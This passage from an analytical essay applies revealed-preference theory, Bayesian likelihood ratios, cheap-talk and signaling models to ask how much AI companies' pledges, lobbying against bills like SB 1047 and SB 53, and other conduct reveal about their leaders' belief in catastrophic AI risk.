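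Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, wanted economists to abandon revealed preference. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer has to know one to infer the other. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who knows that Sam hates wasabi can infer that she made a mistake, while one who thinks she recognised it would infer that she likes it. An observer who knows neither her tastes nor what she thought she was eating can't tell whether she likes wasabi. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, summarises Hausman as saying that any set of choices fits any set of preferences if the observer may pick the beliefs.

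Inferring what the leaders believe from what they chose also requires knowing what they want. Premise 3 supplies this by assuming that they want protection from catastrophe. Step 5 includes the possibility that they do "not care enough", in which case the assumption would be wrong.

Some economists, and lately some philosophers, avoid the difficulty by defining a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. Beck argues against this definition, but even if it were right, it wouldn't help critics of the companies. Under it, "OpenAI preferred a voluntary scheme in 2025" only describes what OpenAI asked for, not what Altman thought AI might do to the world.

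Berneman adds that a choice can mislead an observer about what a person wants, even if the observer knows the person's beliefs. An investor who wants high returns, and expects them from soybeans, may still buy a mutual fund by mistake or in a moment of emotion. The observer would then wrongly conclude that she wants low returns. A large company can make such mistakes in many more ways, because an executive's wishes pass through several departments before they reach a legislator.

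Manski shows that a choice may not reveal whether it came from what a person wants or what they expect. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, say $100, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Manski imagines six types of proposer, who are either selfish or fair and who hold one of three views about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer $50, but two of those four are selfish and do so only because they expect a lower offer to be refused too often. If all six types are equally common, a $50 offer is as likely to come from a selfish player as a fair one, although experimenters had taken even splits as evidence that people prefer fairness.

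Manski's work on education is even closer to the dispute about AI. Researchers who study why young people go to college have to make assumptions about what those people expect to earn. Manski found that if researchers wrongly assume that students consider their own ability when predicting their earnings, they may conclude that students do not care about earnings at all. A critic who assumes that an executive expected SB 1047 to work can make the same error. If the executive thought the bill would achieve nothing, his opposition would look to the critic like indifference to catastrophe.

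### Two executives who oppose the same law

Suppose a calm executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and an alarmed one puts it at 20 per cent. Both think a certain law would prevent one catastrophe in ten, that a catastrophe would cost their company $50 billion, and that complying would cost $100 million. The calm executive opposes the law because, by his estimate, it removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk, worth $50 million, while the alarmed executive ought to support it because, by his, it removes two percentage points, worth $1 billion.

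But suppose he expects the catastrophe in thirty years and discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year, as he might for a new data centre. A $50 billion loss in thirty years then counts as about $2.9 billion today, and two percentage points of that are worth $57 million. He opposes the law too, although he thinks a catastrophe is twenty times as likely as his calm colleague does.

This excuse works only for a distant danger. If the alarmed executive expects the catastrophe in three years, the same discount leaves the law worth about $750 million to him. Amodei wrote in 2024 that serious misuse might be one to three years away, so discounting could not have excused him from acting on that forecast. An executive with such a forecast needs some other reason to give catastrophe little weight. He may count only his shareholders' money, or he may not mind the catastrophe, which is reportedly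 Larry Page's attitude. Obsolete quotes Altman as saying in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." Altman may have been joking, but the alarmed executive in the example could mean it.

An observer could normally tell the two executives apart by offering them a bet, because the odds someone accepts depend on how likely he thinks the event is. But nobody can collect winnings after human extinction. The observer could instead pay each executive now and ask for a larger sum back in ten years if humanity has survived, but a billionaire has little reason to accept, whatever he believes.

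### How far the choice should move an estimate

The choice still counts as evidence, to some degree. Suppose that the leaders of 100 companies see little risk and the leaders of another 100 see much. If 80 companies in the first group and 60 in the second would sign a pledge and oppose a law with similar duties, then 140 companies would do both. Learning only that a company is one of these 140 lowers the chance that its leaders see much risk from 50 per cent to 43 per cent (60 in 140).

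If only 20 of the worried companies would act this way, 100 companies would do so in total, and the chance that the observed company is a worried one is 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the conduct if the leaders see much risk, divided by its probability if they see little. The table keeps the second probability at 0.8 and varies the first.

| Chance that a worried company would do the same | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 50% becomes | An estimate of 80% becomes |
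|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 43% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% | 50% |

The strength of the critics' argument depends on how often a company that was worried about AI would also choose pledges over law. If fear almost always leads a company to want a law, the argument is powerful, but the more other reasons a worried company might have to oppose one, the less its choice reveals about its beliefs.

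Counting real cases does not settle the figure. Two of the four developers whose leaders had publicly voiced alarm by 2024 opposed SB 1047, which gives 0.5. But the sample is only four developers, and they were classed as worried because of their leaders' public warnings, whose sincerity is part of the dispute.

The contents of the bill are a better guide. SB 1047 would have let a court decide which risks were unreasonable, and it was a state bill when several companies wanted federal rules. A worried company had enough reasons to object that 0.6 seems a fair probability that it would oppose the bill, so opposition should lower an estimate of belief by only a few points. SB 53 left fewer such reasons. If the probability is about 0.4 that a worried company would try to get around it, as OpenAI did in 2025, the estimate that OpenAI's leaders believed in the danger falls from 50 to 33 per cent.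 That is a real change, but not enough to conclude that they did not believe in it.

The starting estimate also matters. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI was founded, so an observer might reasonably start with an 80 per cent probability that he believes in the danger. Even a likelihood ratio of 0.25 would then lower the estimate to 50 per cent. Zuckerberg had played down the danger for years. If the observer starts at 10 per cent for him, opposition to SB 1047 lowers the estimate only to 8 per cent.

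The calculation can also include executives who see a high risk of catastrophe but discount it. Suppose that half of all leaders see little risk, a quarter see much risk but discount it, and a quarter see much risk and give it full weight. Leaders in the first two groups each sign a pledge and oppose binding law with probability 0.8, and those in the third do so with probability 0.4. Once a company has done this, the probability that its leader is unworried rises from 50 to 57 per cent, and the probability that its leader discounts the risk rises from 25 to 29 per cent. The probability that its leader gives the risk full weight falls from 25 to 14 per cent. The first group is still twice as likely as the second. The choice is therefore evidence against a leader both believing in the danger and acting on it, but it can't show whether the leader doubts the danger or discounts it.

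Critics can also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, asked for federal preemption and then requested a safe harbour. If these were three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, they would lower an estimate of 50 per cent to 30 per cent. But a single conviction, such as a belief that states should not regulate AI, could explain all three, so the second and third should change the estimate less than the first.

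### Why signing a pledge is weak evidence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine that Sally is joining a company called Rayco, which can give her a demanding job or an easy one. If she would enjoy the demanding job only when she has the ability for it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her whether she does. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to have the ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

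Signing a safety pledge is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe, because they want the government to think them careful whether they put the risk from AI at 1 per cent or 20. A company that keeps its pledge has to pay for some testing, but pledges are still cheap enough for almost any company to sign. Meta signed at the White House and in Seoul alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, even though its chief executive thought the fears were overblown.

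In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed mathematically that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's will tell the truth, but only roughly, and that talk is more informative the closer their interests are.

Suppose an executive's concern about AI lies between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and an official will regulate as strictly as he thinks that concern warrants. The executive would like the rules to be 10 points milder. In the simplest version of the model, the executive can then credibly convey at most two messages. He calls the danger "serious" if his concern is above 70 and "manageable" if it is below. The official takes "serious" to mean 85 on average and "manageable" to mean 35. An executive at exactly 70 would like rules at 60, which is 25 points from either response, so he has no preference between the two messages. A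 more exact statement would not be believable, because executives with greater concern would use it too. If the executive wants rules at least 25 points milder than his concern warrants, nothing he says can credibly tell the official how concerned he is.

This may help explain why the 2023 statement on extinction gave no probability. It also suggests that critics dismiss the warnings too quickly. An executive who wants light regulation but still calls the danger serious is speaking against his own interest, which is some reason to believe him.

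Some executives seem to think that warnings attract regulation. Obsolete, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. The heads of other large technology companies have also played down fears about AI. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction were useful publicity for any company that sells AI, they would presumably have joined in.

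Chipmakers may have had less to gain from sounding worried than young laboratories, which can benefit from it when they try to hire worried researchers. Investors may also take a warning as a sign that the technology is powerful. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, David Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he insisted that their fear is real.

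People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, describe laboratory tests of Sobel and Crawford's model. Participants conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as the model predicts, but they consistently revealed more of the truth than they would have if they cared only about their payoffs. This may not hold for a chief executive whose lawyers have reviewed his speech.

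### When support for a law is informative

Actions can convey a belief as well as words can. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could pick out productive workers if all applicants claim to be productive. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less productive one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 in money and effort, and the productive worker half that. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker would spend 0.75 to gain 1, so he gets the education. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so he doesn't. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing.

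If the requirement drops to 0.8 units, everybody studies, so the employer learns nothing. An act is informative only if it is worthwhile for people who have the trait and too burdensome for people who lack it.

Backing a binding law can meet this condition because a worried leader values the law's protection more than an unworried one does. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million. A leader who sees much risk values the protection at $200 million, and one who sees little values it at nothing. Either leader would earn $30 million of goodwill by supporting the bill. A pledge earns the same goodwill but costs only $5 million. The table gives the average gain or loss in millions of dollars.

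| What the company does | Leader sees little risk | Leader sees much risk |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | +25 | +25 |
| Backs a bill and raises its chance of passing by 10 percentage points | +20 | +40 |
| Backs a bill and raises its chance of passing by 50 percentage points | −20 | +80 |

Both leaders sign the pledge, and both back the bill when their support hardly matters. They act differently only when the company's support could change the result. Endorsing a bill that is certain to pass or certain to fail is therefore almost no evidence of belief. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it, so OpenAI's support probably did little to change the outcome. Anthropic's letter of August 2024 might have had more effect, since SB 1047's outcome was still undecided, but the company hedged so much that the letter is also weak evidence, for a different reason.

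A company's support for a law is not a reliable sign of fear if the law would hurt its rivals. If the bill would also bring the company $60 million of business from competitors who could not cope with it, the unworried leader in the bottom row gains 10 instead of losing 20, so he supports it too. Critics who suspect regulatory capture have this case in mind. An observer should check who would bear the cost of a law before treating support for it as evidence of fear.

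CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues in a 2023 brief on AI that public commitments to test models are "costly signals", because a company that breaks its word damages its reputation. Anthropic lost the trust of some of its closest followers in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause. But breaking a pledge damages a company's reputation only if somebody can tell. The promise to pause was specific enough for that, so it was some evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed in 2023. A promise to "work toward" sharing information was too vague, so it was almost no evidence of belief.

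Companies can also send costly signals without involving a legislature. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability, while publishing a 244-page report on it. An unworried company would have been reluctant to give up sales of the model. Still, a company might fear lawsuits over hacking without fearing extinction, and the announcement was also excellent publicity for the model.

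Because government officials can reward and punish AI companies, a cautious release or a signature on an accord may show mainly that a company wants to keep the government happy as a customer. OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The same article describes a directive of 5 June that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

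### From the company to the person

Lawyers draft a company's letters, lobbyists decide which bills to fight, investors want returns, and a trade group may speak for the company without consulting the chief executive. The calculations so far have left out these divisions and assumed that a company has a single set of beliefs.

A company's choice of pledge over law can be much weaker evidence of its chief executive's beliefs when investors and lawyers also influence the decision. Suppose a chief executive who is worried about AI would, if the decision were his alone, sign the pledge and oppose the law with probability 0.2, and an unworried one would do so with probability 0.8. If we initially think he is 50 per cent likely to be worried, and the company always follows his wishes, its choice of the pledge lowers that estimate to 20 per cent. Now suppose the company follows his wishes only half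 the time, and otherwise investors and lawyers decide, choosing the pledge over the law with probability 0.8. A company with a worried chief executive then chooses the pledge with probability 0.5, one with an unworried chief executive still does so with probability 0.8, and the estimate falls only to 38 per cent.

Executives at the same company can also disagree. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement on AI extinction risk a few weeks before its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was not worried. It is therefore hard to say whose belief, if anyone's, Microsoft's lobbyist was expressing when he called the company neutral on SB 1047.

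Google's position is even harder to interpret. Hassabis signed the statement, and Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, told an interviewer in 2023 that humanity might someday lose control of the technology. Of the founders, Page reportedly doesn't mind the danger, and Sergey Brin appears to have said nothing about it in public. Google asked for changes to SB 1047 and opposed the bill without them. That position is consistent with Hassabis's fears if he lost an argument within the company, disliked the bill, or wasn't consulted.

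A company's positions can still be evidence of its executives' own views. Zuckerberg controls Meta much more firmly than Hassabis controls Google, so Meta's positions are better evidence of what Zuckerberg wants than Google's are of what Hassabis wants. A chief executive who loses an internal argument about human extinction can also say so publicly, or leave. If he does neither for several years, that is some evidence that he accepts the result. It is weaker evidence that he thinks the danger is small, because he may believe he does more good by staying.

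### Observations that would be more telling

Some conduct would be much stronger evidence of a company's beliefs than signing a pledge and writing a letter opposing legislation. The probabilities in the next table are guesses meant to show how the cases compare.

| Observation | Chance if leaders see little risk | Chance if they see much | An estimate of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company signs a pledge with no penalty | 0.9 | 0.95 | 51% |
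| Company supports a law that is sure to pass | 0.6 | 0.8 | 57% |
| Company opposes a cheap federal law that binds all its rivals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Company supports a costly law that could fail without its help | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Chief executive dismisses the danger in a private message | 0.3 | 0.02 | 6% |

If a company opposed a federal law that was cheap to comply with and bound every rival, that would count heavily against the view that it was worried about AI. It could not cite most of the respectable reasons for opposition, such as a patchwork of state rules, high costs or competitors who escaped the law. A worried company might still oppose such a law because it distrusted the regulator. No frontier developer has clearly faced this choice. The House draft of June 2026 came close, but it also overrode state laws, so a company could oppose it because it wanted stronger rules.

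An observer should treat a company's support for a costly law as considerable evidence that it is worried, but count a lack of support only slightly against it. In the table, 90 per cent of unworried companies and 60 per cent of worried ones would not support such a law, so a lack of support lowers the estimated chance that a company is worried only from 50 to 40 per cent.

Timing can also help show whether a company believes in its stated position. A company that asks for binding rules when the government is hostile to them gains less goodwill from officials than one that asks when they are popular, so its request is stronger evidence of belief. Continuing to ask after a law had begun to delay its own models would be stronger evidence still.

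Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect, in percentages, and to let them give a range if they are unsure. He found that survey respondents could often give useful answers this way. Executives have more reason to distort their answers than students or workers do, but a number is at least easier to compare with later conduct than a remark that things could go "quite wrong". A legislator could ask each chief executive to estimate the chance of a catastrophe within ten years, and then the chance if a particular bill became law. The second answer matters more because the value of a law depends on how much risk it removes. If an executive put the two figures at 20 and 10 per cent and the company then fought the bill, the executive would need to explain why the company opposed a law that he or she expected to halve the risk.

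Private records would be better evidence, since executives did not write them to impress legislators. A message in which a chief executive told his lobbyists to fight a bill he thought would save lives would support the charge of indifference, and one in which he called the extinction talk useful nonsense would support the charge of insincerity. An employee of a leading laboratory who had discussed the matter with the people concerned "in very private settings" told Obsolete that he or she thought the worry was usually genuine. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it concerns the executives themselves rather than their companies' lobbying.

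Personal sacrifices are also easier to interpret than company decisions, which can reflect the views of many people. When Saunders and Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI over safety, the decision was clearly their own and not one made by investors or a trade group. If an executive gave up shares or his position for the sake of a safety rule, that would be stronger evidence of his beliefs than his company's entire lobbying record.
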